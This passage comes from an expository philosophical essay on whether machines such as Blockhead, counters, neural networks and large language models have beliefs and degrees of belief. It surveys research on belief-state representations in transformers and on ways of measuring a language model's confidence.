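The table and the counter respond differently if we interfere with them. Suppose both have seen two red balls, and an engineer changes the counter's odds on urn A from 4:1 to 1:1. If the next ball is white, the counter will divide the odds by three and give urn A a probability of 0.25. The change will affect every later answer too. If she instead changes the table's entry for "red, red" from 0.8 to 0.5, the table's answer after a white ball will still be 0.57, because that answer is in a different row.

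Beliefs seem more like the counter's odds in this respect. If Anna becomes more confident of rain, she changes her mind about the umbrella, the picnic and the washing all at once. Some philosophers compare beliefs to a map for this reason. If we move a mountain on a map, we also change its distance from the coast and the direction of the path to it, without redrawing anything else.

McCarthy made a similar point about deliberate action. He wanted to call a machine's output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. This test requires a description of the machine in which we can change its intentions and leave the rest alone. Blockhead has no single part that we could change to give it a different opinion about rain, so we would have to rewrite a vast number of separate entries.

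This identifies what Blockhead lacks better than the remark that it only uses memory, since people use memory too. Anna knows that 7 × 8 is 56 without working it out, and she still believes it, because she can use it to check a bill or correct a child's homework.

A behaviourist can't use this reply, though, because it implies that two machines with exactly the same outward dispositions can have different beliefs if they work differently inside, which is what Block set out to show. A functionalist can use it, but then has to say how many answers must depend on a single state before it counts as a belief, since some machines fall between the table and the counter, storing some answers and calculating others.

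Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed in 2005 that Blockhead isn't intelligent, but disagreed about why. He compared it to a man who woos someone with romantic poetry that a friend is whispering to him. The words aren't the man's own, just as Blockhead's replies all come from its programmers.

This fits the test for judgement that we took from Good's paper, which Blockhead fails because it didn't work out or learn anything for itself. But if we make belief itself depend on who wrote the answers, we have to accept the odd consequence that two physically identical machines could differ in whether they have beliefs. If a faulty printer produced an identical table by an incredible accident, only the original would contain somebody else's answers.

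### Accepting that it believes

The remaining reply is that Blockhead does have beliefs. Schwitzgebel defends what he calls superficialism, the view that only fairly obvious facts about something determine what it believes. Its detailed inner workings don't matter, except as the cause of those facts. Behaviourism is one version of this view, and it implies that a lump of balsa wood would believe plaid dungarees were hideous if it always behaved exactly like someone who finds them hideous. Schwitzgebel doesn't think that such wood is physically possible.

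Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who is disposed to act and feel in certain ways, and if we found one with a very unusual brain, we wouldn't conclude that she was really an introvert. He also argues from what we use the word "belief" for. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, feels and reasons in the same way, but his mind is built differently, so we say he "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what they have in common, since that is what matters when we buy them presents. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already is that word, or should be.

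This is persuasive about Jordan, but less so about Blockhead. We care about more than how something will behave. If a machine has a false belief, we may want to correct it, and McCarthy counted help with repairs as one of the reasons for talking about beliefs. Knowing the false belief would help us find the wrong entries in Blockhead, but we would have to correct them one by one, whereas with the counter we can correct a single number.

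Schwitzgebel's own version of superficialism doesn't imply that Blockhead is a full believer. He counts conscious experiences, such as the surprise someone feels on finding out she was wrong, among the obvious facts, so something with no experiences could at best be a borderline case. For machines, he suggests a separate term, "belief*", which requires the right dispositions but no consciousness. He expects people to find the asterisk a nuisance and eventually drop it, changing the meaning of "belief".

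Blockhead would seem to have beliefs* about almost everything, because it would give the same answer whenever asked, draw the obvious conclusions, and change its answer when given new evidence. After two red balls, the small table would likewise believe* to degree 0.8 that the urn was A. Anyone who finds this absurd has to give up the idea that dispositions are enough.

But a superficialist can accept it and still deny that the table makes probability judgements. If Anna is 30% confident of rain only because a forecaster gave her that figure, she has the degree of belief, but the forecaster made the judgement. Similarly, the table may have a degree of belief about the urn, but the counter made the judgement.

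## How can a physical state carry a probability?

The counter reached its judgement about the urn by multiplying and dividing odds. But a real counter contains beads, gears or voltages, not odds. Something has to make these stand for a probability of 0.8 that the urn is A, and not for a probability of 0.2, a price, or nothing at all.

### Numbers, counts, spikes and samples

The most direct way to hold a probability is to store it as a number. Eight switches in the positions 01001101 represent 77 in binary, so a weather app could use them to store a 77% chance of rain. A word processor could use the same eight switches to store a capital M. The switches represent a probability in the app only because the rest of the program uses them that way.

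A stored probability doesn't determine how far new evidence should change it. Suppose two machines both give a probability of 2/3 to the next ball being red, but one has seen 4 draws and the other has seen 400. If the next ball is red, the machine with 4 draws should raise its probability noticeably, while the other should hardly change. A machine that stores counts can get this right, because the counts determine both the present probability and how far the next ball should move it. The chess program's weights were similar in that none of them was a probability, but White's chances followed from them.

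Brains may represent probabilities with patterns of activity across many neurons, which neuroscientists call probabilistic population codes. Suppose a faint light appears on a monkey's left or right, with equal probability. One group of neurons fires an average of 6 spikes (brief electrical pulses) if the light is on the left and 3 if it is on the right, and another group does the reverse. If spikes occur randomly and independently of one another, each spike from the "left" group doubles the odds that the light is on the left, and each spike from the "right" group halves them. Five spikes from the "left" group and three from the "right" group give odds of 2² = 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Ten and six give odds of 2⁴ = 16 to 1, or about 0.94. The ratio of "left" to "right" spikes is the same in both cases, but the larger total makes the evidence stronger.

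In a 2007 experiment by Yang and Shadlen, which Icard describes in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, monkeys saw a series of shapes and then looked left or right for a reward. Each shape counted by a certain amount towards one side. The firing rates of some neurons followed the logarithm of the odds, changed after each new shape and predicted which way the monkeys would look. So these neurons seem to weigh evidence with logarithms, as Turing did. But Icard notes that codes like this work best when a few numbers can summarise the possibilities. It is harder to see how such a code could cover all the possible meanings of a sentence.

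A system can also hold a probability as a tendency to produce samples. If it repeatedly simulates drawing a ball, and the ball is red 70% of the time, we could say that its probability of red is 0.7, even if no part of it stores that number. This seems to revive the idea that a degree of belief is a chance of doing something, which didn't work for the machine with the Geiger counter.

### Three reds in four draws

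The case of counts is the easiest to examine closely. Suppose a machine watches someone draw balls from an urn and put them back, and nobody has told it what proportion of the balls are red. It has seen 3 red balls in 4 draws, and it stores only two counters, 3 for red and 1 for white. We can read these counters as a probability with the formula

P(next ball is red) = (r + 1) / (n + 2),

where r is the number of reds and n is the number of draws. This gives 4/6 = 2/3. If the next ball is red, the counters change to 4 and 1, and the probability rises to 5/7. The machine with 400 draws would have to have seen 267 reds to reach 2/3, and another red would raise its probability only to about 0.6675.

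Nothing inside the machine is equal to 2/3, so we might suspect that the probability exists only in our formula. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give a condition that such a formula has to meet. A reading of a machine, in their sense, has two parts. It matches each state of the machine with a set of beliefs, and it includes a model of how the world produces the machine's inputs. We can then work out what the machine believes after an input in two ways:

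- Convert its old state into beliefs, then update them with the usual rule for conditional probability.
- Let the machine change state, then convert its new state into beliefs.

The reading is consistent if the answers always agree.

We can check this for the counters. Let h be the proportion of red balls in the urn, and suppose that the machine starts out treating every proportion as equally likely. After 3 reds and 1 white, the reading gives each proportion a weight of 20h³(1 − h), where the 20 makes the weights add up to 1 over all proportions. With counters of 4 and 1, the weight is 30h⁴(1 − h). For a red ball, the condition is

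old weight × chance of red given h = overall probability of red × new weight

20h³(1 − h) × h = 2/3 × 30h⁴(1 − h).

Both sides are 20h⁴(1 − h), so the reading passes. The same is true for a white ball and for any other counts.

Some interpretations of the counters fail this condition. If we took 2/3 to be the machine's probability of white, drawing a red ball would make it more confident that the next ball will be white. Someone who thinks the urn has a fixed, unknown proportion of red balls should never respond in this way. The condition therefore restricts how we can interpret the counters, and we can check whether an interpretation meets it by watching how the counters change.

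It doesn't select a single reading, though. The formula we used is Carnap's, for two colours and with λ = 2. With λ = 10, the same counters give (3 + 5)/(4 + 10), or about 0.57, and this reading is equally consistent. Virgo and colleagues also give a reading with a different model, on which there are only two possibilities, an urn with 75% red balls and one with 25%. Each red ball then triples the odds on the mostly red urn and each white ball divides them by three. After three reds and one white the odds are 9 to 1, and the probability that the next ball is red is

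0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

The difference between 2/3 and 0.7 is small, but it grows if the machine sees 60 reds in the next 100 draws. On the reading where any proportion is possible, its probability of red is about 0.6. If only 75% and 25% are possible, the machine is practically certain that the urn has 75% red balls, so its probability of red is about 0.75.

Virgo and colleagues conclude that we can't tell which of several consistent readings is correct from the way the machine's states change alone. They leave open that a wider context could settle it, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for. How the machine uses its counters also matters. Suppose another part of the machine uses them to price bets on red. If it pays up to 60p for a bet that returns £1 after 60 reds in 100 draws, that is a good reason to prefer the reading that gives 0.6. If nothing ever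 uses the counters, it is hard to see what could make one reading the correct one.

### A light switch with opinions

Consistency is also too easy to achieve. We can read any machine as having the same beliefs in every state. For instance, we could say that a stone is always 50% confident that some coin will land heads, and that nothing that happens to the stone is evidence about the coin. This reading is consistent because the stone's beliefs never change and it never gets evidence that should change them.

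We can even give a light switch beliefs that change. Suppose we read "up" as 80% confidence that a certain lamp in Paris is on, and "down" as 20% confidence. In the model that goes with this reading, each flick of the switch turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on, and the flicks are not themselves evidence about the lamp. If the switch is up and someone flicks it, its confidence that the lamp is on should fall from 80% to 20%, which is what its new position means. If nobody flicks it, neither its position nor its confidence should change. The reading therefore passes, even if there is no such lamp.

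Virgo and colleagues made the condition independent of the machine's surroundings because someone can reason well from false assumptions. Anna might believe she is in London when she is in Paris and still update correctly on everything she sees. As a result, the test can only rule out readings, and can't show that a machine believes anything.

### Does everything with a boundary have beliefs?

The free energy principle, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, appears to imply that beliefs are everywhere. According to a common summary of it, anything that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings can be described as holding Bayesian beliefs about what lies outside. The part of the theory that matters here goes roughly as follows:

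1. The system and its surroundings fluctuate, but the probabilities of their various states stay the same over time.
2. A boundary separates the inside from the outside. Once we know the state of the boundary, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside.
3. Each state of the boundary goes with an average state of the inside and an average state of the outside. We can use this to pair inside states with outside states.
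4. We then read each inside state as a belief about the outside, in the form of a bell curve centred on the outside state it is paired with.

Suppose a stone's surface is its boundary. When the surface is at 20°C, the interior averages 18°C and the air averages 23°C. On this reading, a stone with an interior at 18°C believes that the air is at about 23°C, with some uncertainty.

This doesn't work for every system with a boundary. If an average interior temperature of 18°C went with two different surface temperatures, we couldn't pair it with a single air temperature. The probabilities also have to stay the same over time, which they don't over the whole life of an animal that grows up and dies. Virgo and colleagues say that Friston's standard 2019 account has known problems, citing 2021 critiques by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai and by Aguilera and colleagues. A 2021 revision of the theory no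 longer assumes that the outside can affect the inside only through the boundary, which makes it harder to treat the boundary as something like a set of senses.

Even where the pairing works, it isn't clear that the stone's beliefs would change in the right way. Virgo and colleagues do not know whether Friston's theory satisfies any condition like theirs. They expect that a suitable condition would require only approximate updating, because the theory describes approximate updating. Exact updating is probably too strict a requirement. They prove that if a machine has a finite number of states, and any input might take it from any state to any other, then every consistent reading gives it the same beliefs in every state. In Friston's equations, random disturbances affect the inside, so if a similar result holds for continuous quantities like temperature, no exact reading of the stone would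 give it beliefs that change.

The theory also derives the stone's beliefs from how temperatures actually vary around it, so it has difficulty with a believer whose assumptions about its surroundings are systematically wrong, as people's often are. Defenders can reply that the theory only describes how systems appear to behave. That is a reasonable use, but the light switch also appears to have beliefs on a suitable reading. The stone's interior is a fairly good thermometer, but nothing in the stone uses it to choose, predict or correct anything.

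### Chances of acting

The switches in the weather app and the counters in the urn machine stand for probabilities because of how something else uses them. A machine's chance of acting is already a probability without any interpretation, but that doesn't make it a judgement about the weather. The machine with the Geiger counter had such a chance, and the chance stayed the same whatever the weather.

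In 1958, the British physicist Donald MacKay proposed an arrangement that would remove this fault. One process would set the conditional probabilities of another process's decisions. For example, one part of a machine could watch the sky and turn a dial that controls how often another part prints "rain". The chance might be 0.9 under dark clouds and 0.1 under a clear sky. If the machine learnt that dark clouds often pass without rain, it could lower the chance it sets for dark clouds. The chance of printing "rain" would then respond to evidence, much as a degree of belief should.

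But even a chance that responds to evidence needn't be a degree of belief. Suppose a machine has to guess the colour of each ball drawn from an urn, and it has learnt that 70% are red. As when the urn machine had to name the urn, it does best by always giving the likelier answer, which is right 70% of the time. Guessing red with a chance of 0.7 would be right in only

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

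of cases. The machine that always guesses red has a chance of 1 of doing so, but its degree of belief in red is still 0.7.

People in experiments often predict events roughly in proportion to how often they happen, which psychologists call probability matching. If event A happens on 70% of trials and event B on 30%, about 70% of people may predict A. This could be because each person has a 70% chance of predicting A, or because seven people in ten always predict A and the other three always predict B. To tell these explanations apart, we need several guesses from the same person, but people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them.

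### Samples from an inner model

In the American philosopher Thomas Icard's account, a degree of belief is a "sampling propensity", the chance that a person's internal model of a situation produces an example of a certain kind. The model produces the example before she acts, and the chance of this may differ from the chance that she acts in a certain way.

Icard illustrates this with a small neural network that generates descriptions of rooms. It has five units, for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, and ten weights, one for each pair. The units repeatedly switch on or off at random, and each is more likely to be on when the units it tends to go with are on. After a while, whichever units are on represent a possible room. If we hold the window and lamp on and let the others vary, 81% of the rooms it generates contain a chair. If we hold the stove and sink on instead, only 24%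 do.

The example partly answers the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued in 1986 that people can't hold every probability they might need, because there are too many combinations. Even with five pieces of furniture there are 32 possible rooms, and Icard counts 80 conditional probabilities one could ask about. With 40 features there are over a trillion possible rooms, but a network of this type would need only 780 weights. Such a network can represent a great many sets of probabilities, though not every possible set, without storing the probabilities themselves.

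According to Icard, a subjective probability should capture how likely things look from the believer's point of view, respond to evidence, and guide action together with the believer's desires. A sampling propensity can meet these conditions if the believer uses the samples appropriately.

Icard's view can apply even to a deterministic machine, whose state fixes which room it will imagine next. The chance of that room is 1 in one sense, but Icard only needs chances in the sense in which a roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on a particular number, and for all we know, the exact speed of the wheel and ball settles that result. In the same sense, a program that produces random-looking numbers from a formula could have an 81% chance of putting a chair in a room it imagines.

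### From samples to choices

The number of samples explains how a chance of acting and a degree of belief can come apart. Suppose the machine at the urn has an internal model that produces red 70% of the time. Before each guess, it takes some samples from the model and guesses whichever colour came up more often. If it takes three, it guesses red when all three are red or when exactly two are, so its chance of guessing red is

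0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78.

The same calculation for other numbers of samples gives:

| Samples before each guess | Chance of guessing red | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| 11 | 92% | 67% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 70% |

The model's propensity to produce red is 0.7 in every row. With a single sample, the machine's chance of guessing red equals its degree of belief in red, and with many samples, it almost always guesses the more probable option. An observer can work out the machine's degree of belief from how often it guesses red, but only if they know how many samples it takes. A machine that guesses red 78% of the time might be taking three samples from a model that produces red 70% of the time, or one sample from a model that produces it 78% of the time.

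More samples take more time, so it can make sense to take only a few when a mistake wouldn't matter much. According to Icard, Vul and colleagues (2014) compared several decades of experiments and found that people guessed as if they had taken more samples when more was at stake.

The delivery robot could also use samples to choose a route. Suppose its model produces an open bridge 60% of the time. The long route takes 15 minutes. The short route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 40 if it is closed, an average of 22, so the long route is better. The robot's choice depends on how many samples it takes, even though the model's probability for the bridge stays the same. With one sample, it will choose the short route 60% of the time. If it takes five and adds up the imagined times, it will choose the short route only when all five show an open bridge, which happens about 8% of the time.

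Some evidence suggests that people have models they can sample from. Icard describes a 2008 study in which Vul and Pashler asked people the same factual questions twice. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than a single guess, and averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. If each person had stored one best answer and reported it unchanged both times, averaging would not have improved accuracy.

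Sampling could also explain how people whose internal models are coherent give incoherent answers. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people judged that an English word was more likely to end in "ing" than to have "n" as its second-last letter, although every word ending in "ing" has "n" there. Icard suggests that they may have searched their memories separately for each type of word, and that "ing" words are easier to find. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) point out that using the raw proportion of samples as an estimate tends to give extreme values. If an event has a 10% probability, four samples will contain no examples of it about two-thirds of the time, and it will look impossible. They argue that correcting for this makes people's judgements incoherent. Suppose someone's four samples of tomorrow's weather are two rainy days, one snowy day and one dry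 day, and she corrects each proportion with (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r is the number of samples of that type and n is the total. She gets 1/2 for rain, 1/3 for snow and 1/3 for a dry day, which add up to more than 1.

Not every judgement relies on sampling. If a die has five red faces and one green one, any sensible person asked to guess the next roll will say red. Someone who took three mental samples would still say green about 1 time in 14. Icard accepts that people probably don't use samples for easy questions like this, or for questions about things like an unsolved problem in computer science, where they mostly rely on expert opinion.

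A harder case for his view is a hiker who meets a snake. She may immediately imagine it biting her, although she knows few snakes in the area are dangerous. Some psychologists think our minds sample extreme outcomes much more often than they happen, so that we don't overlook them. Icard is inclined to say that the samples show what her mind really treats as probable. But the hiker might happily bet £10 to win £1 that the snake is harmless, and still step back because a bite would be so bad. If we treated her chance of imagining a bite as her degree of belief, and then considered how bad a bite would be, we would count its badness twice. It would be better to say that her degree of belief depends on how the rest of her mind uses the samples, including whether it corrects for sampling extreme outcomes too often.

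### Belief states in small transformers

Engineers design counters to hold probabilities, but nobody specifies how a trained neural network represents anything. Researchers can still record all of the network's internal activity, whereas a psychologist can only guess at the model in someone's head.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. The sequences came from processes with hidden states. One process repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who doesn't know where in this cycle a sequence begins should give each position a probability of 1/3. If she sees a 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random digit,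 so there is a 2/3 probability that the fixed 1 comes next. If she then sees a 1, she can be certain it was the fixed 1 and that the random digit comes next. Shai and colleagues call her probabilities for the positions at any moment her belief state.

A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. Before seeing any digits, the observer gives a probability of 1/2 to the next digit being 0. After seeing "01", she gives it the same probability, but she also knows that the digit after the next one will be 0.

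Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief state for every sequence that a transformer might receive. Then they looked for a weighted sum of the network's internal activity that would recover it. For a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The same pattern appeared in the network's activity and became clearer during training. The weighted sum also worked on sequences that the researchers hadn't used to find it. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the pattern disappeared.

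A network that represented only its prediction of the next symbol would show the same fractal, because for that process the prediction carries the same information as the belief state. Stronger evidence comes from a process that produces two random binary digits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next digit, so a network that represented only that prediction should treat them as the same. But the distances between the network's internal representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For the distances between next-digit predictions, the R² was only 0.31. The belief-state pattern was spread over several layers of the network, and the last layer alone didn't contain it.

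This is much better evidence of a probability inside a machine than we had for the light switch. We chose the light switch's beliefs to suit its two positions, and could have chosen almost any others. Shai and colleagues calculated the beliefs from the process in advance, allowed themselves only a weighted sum, and had to use the same sum for every sequence. But the evidence is limited, because an observer can often recover information that a system never uses, as with the temperature inside the stone.

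### The results of 2025 and 2026

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) sets out a test of whether such networks have learnt how to update or have only memorised what to say in familiar cases.

Each sequence comes from a new process with five hidden states, and a short header describes the process. After every observation, the network has to give the probability of each state. It trains on sequences of 20 observations. If it still gives the right probabilities on longer sequences, it must have learnt a procedure that it can keep applying.

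Processes that produce zeros and ones are also very different from ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an experiment with more realistic text. The researchers steered one language model through eight hidden states, arranged in a ring, as it wrote documents, and then trained another model on those documents. A weighted sum of the trained model's activity recovered what an ideal observer would believe about the current state, though with more noise. R² was about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the eight states equally often, which the researchers attribute to the trained model having learnt which states can follow which. The difference is modest, which suggests that much of the match came from simply recognising the current state.

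In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six existing language models without training them further. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q ...", generated by 40 different hidden processes. They had designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the models' training data was unlikely to include them. A model therefore had to infer both how the process behaved and which state it was in. The models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

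After that, a weighted sum of a model's activity recovered the correct belief state with a best R² of between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. With shuffled or random belief states, the match was extremely poor. On four representative processes, the most closely examined model predicted only about as well as a simple method that uses just the last 4 to 11 letters. The smallest model sometimes did no better than a method that uses just the last letter. For most combinations of model and process, the internal activity contained enough information for better predictions than the model made.

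Balcells and colleagues tested whether the models used their belief states by altering the activity where they had found those states. This is the same kind of test as changing the odds in the urn counter and watching its later answers. The predictions stayed about as good as before when the changes kept the belief state appropriate to the sequence, but became substantially worse when the researchers substituted an unrelated belief state.

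## Do language models have degrees of belief?

Balcells and colleagues found belief states inside language models, but these were about the process that produced a string of letters. People who ask how confident a language model is usually want to know how strongly it believes a particular claim, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A language model produces many probabilities, but none of them is obviously its degree of belief in such a claim.

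Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To generate text, the program that runs the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that a language model's token probabilities measure how likely a token is to appear in a text, so they aren't degrees of belief in propositions. After "Flat-earthers say that the earth is", the token "flat" should get a high probability, whatever the model's own view of the earth, if it has one. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" should get a probability below 1 even if the model has no doubt about the capital, because the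 text might continue "famous for its museums".

A token probability might still reasonably count as a degree of belief about text after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict how a vast collection of text continues. But developers usually then fine-tune the model, often by rewarding the kinds of answer that people rate highly. This shifts its probabilities towards whatever earns the reward, making them more like a machine's chance of printing "rain", which needn't be a degree of belief even if that chance varies with the weather.

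### Five ways to measure a model's confidence

Researchers have tried to get from a model's outputs or inner workings to its degree of belief in several ways:

- They ask the model how confident it is and take the number it gives.
- They ask the same question many times. If the model names Fincher in 95 of 100 separate runs, they infer a degree of belief of about 0.95.
- They ask whether a claim is true or false and look up the probability of the token "True".
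- They train a second program, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.
- They give the model bets or other decisions and work backwards from its choices, roughly as Ramsey proposed for people.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who attribute a degree of belief to a model generally mean it literally. They think it is plausible that models have degrees of belief, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have them, the usual measurements may be wrong.

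Keeling and Street give a good argument that scientists who say "the model is 75% confident" mean it literally. Many of these scientists want models to be honest about their own confidence, and some explicitly warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning would make no sense if they only wanted developers to train the model to give a useful number. The phrase also doesn't seem to be shorthand for a token probability, because scientists attribute confidence about films and medicine, not just about which token comes next. However, the argument only concerns what the scientists mean, and they could all be mistaken about the models.

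Keeling and Street consider what language models can do as evidence that the models have degrees of belief. Some models can find their way around a simulated place by typing "move left" and "move right", then describe its layout. Degrees of belief about the place would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether a claim is true, but Keeling and Street note that the activity might not be a belief. If a model had desires that were stronger for true claims than for false ones, a probe could use them to pick out the true claims. A probe could also work by detecting a belief that is simply on or off and so has no degree.

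### Turning the temperature up and down

Because the program picks tokens at random, with some more likely to be picked than others, a model that answers "95%" might have answered "80%" on another run. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly reveal a degree of belief. People's answers vary a little too, and averaging many reports would reduce the problem. But the average also depends on how the program makes its random choices.

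The user can change the lottery with a setting called temperature. The model first gives each token a score, x, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

P(token) = e^(x/T) / (the sum of e^(x/T) over all tokens),

where T is the temperature. Suppose that at the standard setting of T = 1, "True" has a probability of 0.75 and "False" has 0.25. The odds on "True" are 3 to 1, and changing the temperature raises them to the power 1/T:

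| Temperature | Odds on "True" | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3² = 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | √3 ≈ 1.73 to 1 | about 0.63 |

The model's scores are the same in every row. If it has a degree of belief about Fincher, that belief should depend on what it has learnt, and it is hard to see how the user could change it by changing a setting.

In defence of the measurement, Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature developers used in training, typically 1, isn't arbitrary. Training repeatedly corrected the model's probabilities at that setting, so those are the ones that reflect what it learnt.

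The reply works well for pre-training, which rewards a model for matching how often each token follows a given text, but it is less convincing for fine-tuning that rewards correct answers. Like the machine that guessed the colours of balls, a model fine-tuned this way does best by always giving the more likely answer, so it should answer "True" whenever its degree of belief in a claim is above 0.5. If fine-tuning succeeded completely, the probability of "True" at the training temperature would be 1 for every such claim, and the model would give the same answer each time if asked 100 times.

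"Top-p" sampling can distort the results in the same way. It limits the program to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. If p is 0.7 and "True" has a probability of 0.75, that set contains only "True", so the model will always give that answer. Keeling and Street suggest setting p to 1, which leaves the model's learnt probabilities unchanged. They still see no explanation of why agreement between answers should reveal a degree of belief. Icard's sampling account might supply one, but only if the answers are samples from an internal model of the situation.

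### From "yes" to a degree of belief

Reading the token probabilities directly avoids the lottery, but we still need a rule to turn them into a degree of belief. Suppose someone asks a model "Is it the case that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and the probabilities for its answer are:

- "Yes": 0.60
- "Yeah": 0.06
- "No": 0.22
- "Probably": 0.08
- anything irrelevant, such as "triangle": 0.04

If we look only at "Yes", we get 0.60. That is too low, because "Yeah" means the same thing. Adding the two gives 0.66, but this is also too low, since some of the probability went to answers like "triangle" that have nothing to do with Fincher. Hofweber and colleagues therefore propose dividing by the total for answers that agree or disagree:

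degree of belief = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)) = 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.22) = 0.75.

They include longer answers too, such as "I couldn't agree more", and suggest using only "yes" and "no" as a practical approximation.

Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it. They accept that we can ignore "triangle", but "probably" expresses an attitude to the claim, so they see no principled reason to leave it out. Including it is also awkward. If "yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, the 0.12 measures how likely the word "probably" is, while the word itself expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine the two.

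Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out deliberately. They think a model should say "I'm certain" only if its degree of belief is high. If those words helped to determine the degree of belief, we could no longer check whether the model was using them properly. This is a sensible reason for leaving them out, and including "probably" would make little difference in our example. Counting it entirely as assent would give 0.74/0.96, or about 0.77, and counting it entirely as dissent would give about 0.69. The objection is more serious for a model that nearly always hedges, because a few stray "yes" and "no" tokens would then determine the result.

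A model may also give different probabilities in response to questions that mean the same thing, such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight ..." Keeling and Street think it would be arbitrary to prefer one wording. The formula also allows a model's degrees of belief in a claim and in its negation to add up to more than 1. Hofweber and colleagues don't consider this a fault in the definition, because a believer can be irrational. But if a slight change in wording changes the probability a lot, the measurement may be at fault rather than the model.

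Hofweber and colleagues also accept that their definition would fail for a model that lies, because they rely on a model's answers to reveal its beliefs.

### Does a belief have to aim at the truth?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state counts as a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so they don't think that every model with suitable token probabilities has beliefs. If Anna falsely believes that she is head chef at a French restaurant, her belief is defective, whereas imagining the same thing isn't defective just because it is false.

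Hofweber and colleagues think the internal states of a pre-trained model don't meet this condition, even if they represent the world, because their purpose is to help predict text. A false but simple picture of the world would serve that purpose perfectly well if it predicted the text better than a true one. Fine-tuning can change this by rewarding truthful answers. Giving the model a camera might too, as might training it on text that developers have chosen because it is true. But Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters reward what they believe to be true, so the connection with truth may not be close enough.

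Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are more open to the idea that pre-trained models have beliefs. They warn against inferring how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, but people still keep track of the truth about many things, partly because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might similarly keep track of the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

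Hofweber and colleagues could accept all this and reply that the model's states are usefully true even though truth isn't their purpose. But they would then have to treat a model trained on text selected for its truth differently from one trained on the same text by luck, even though the two could be physically identical. The earlier examples of Blockhead and the faulty printer had the same odd consequence. If we want beliefs to explain what a model does now, the developers' reasons for choosing its training text seem to make no difference.

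### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that we can find out what models believe from their behaviour alone. We could encourage people to report their beliefs honestly by paying them for accurate forecasts. Suppose Anna is 70% confident of rain and will receive 1 − (1 − r)² pounds if it rains and 1 − r² pounds if it doesn't, where r is the probability she reports. If she reports 0.7, she can expect 0.7 × £0.91 + 0.3 × £0.51 = £0.79. If she reports 0.9, she can expect £0.75. Reporting her actual confidence maximises her expected payment, so she has a reason to be honest if she wants money. A model can't collect the payment, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could.

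They also thought that models behaved in too few ways, since they only output text and didn't plan far ahead. This objection is weaker now that models play whole games against each other. In any case, researchers can also look inside a model, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something they find there is like a belief:

- Accuracy: it should usually be right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
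- Coherence: it should roughly obey logic or the rules of probability, apply to combinations of claims, and stay the same when someone rewords a claim.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- Use: the model should use it in the way that a believer uses beliefs to decide what to do or say.

All four come in degrees. Accuracy isn't enough on its own. Azaria and Mitchell's early probes, trained on claims such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", were very good at separating true from false. When Herrmann and Levinstein added claims such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is close to chance. It fell even when they gave the probes some training on other negated claims. So what the probes had found in the model's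 activity wasn't its belief about the whole sentence.

Coherence isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs. The properties "true", "believed by most Westerners" and "true and easy to verify" can all be fairly consistent across sentences, and a probe might find any of them. Coherence is still useful because we can test it without knowing the right answer. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't be 80% confident that it does and 80% confident that it doesn't.

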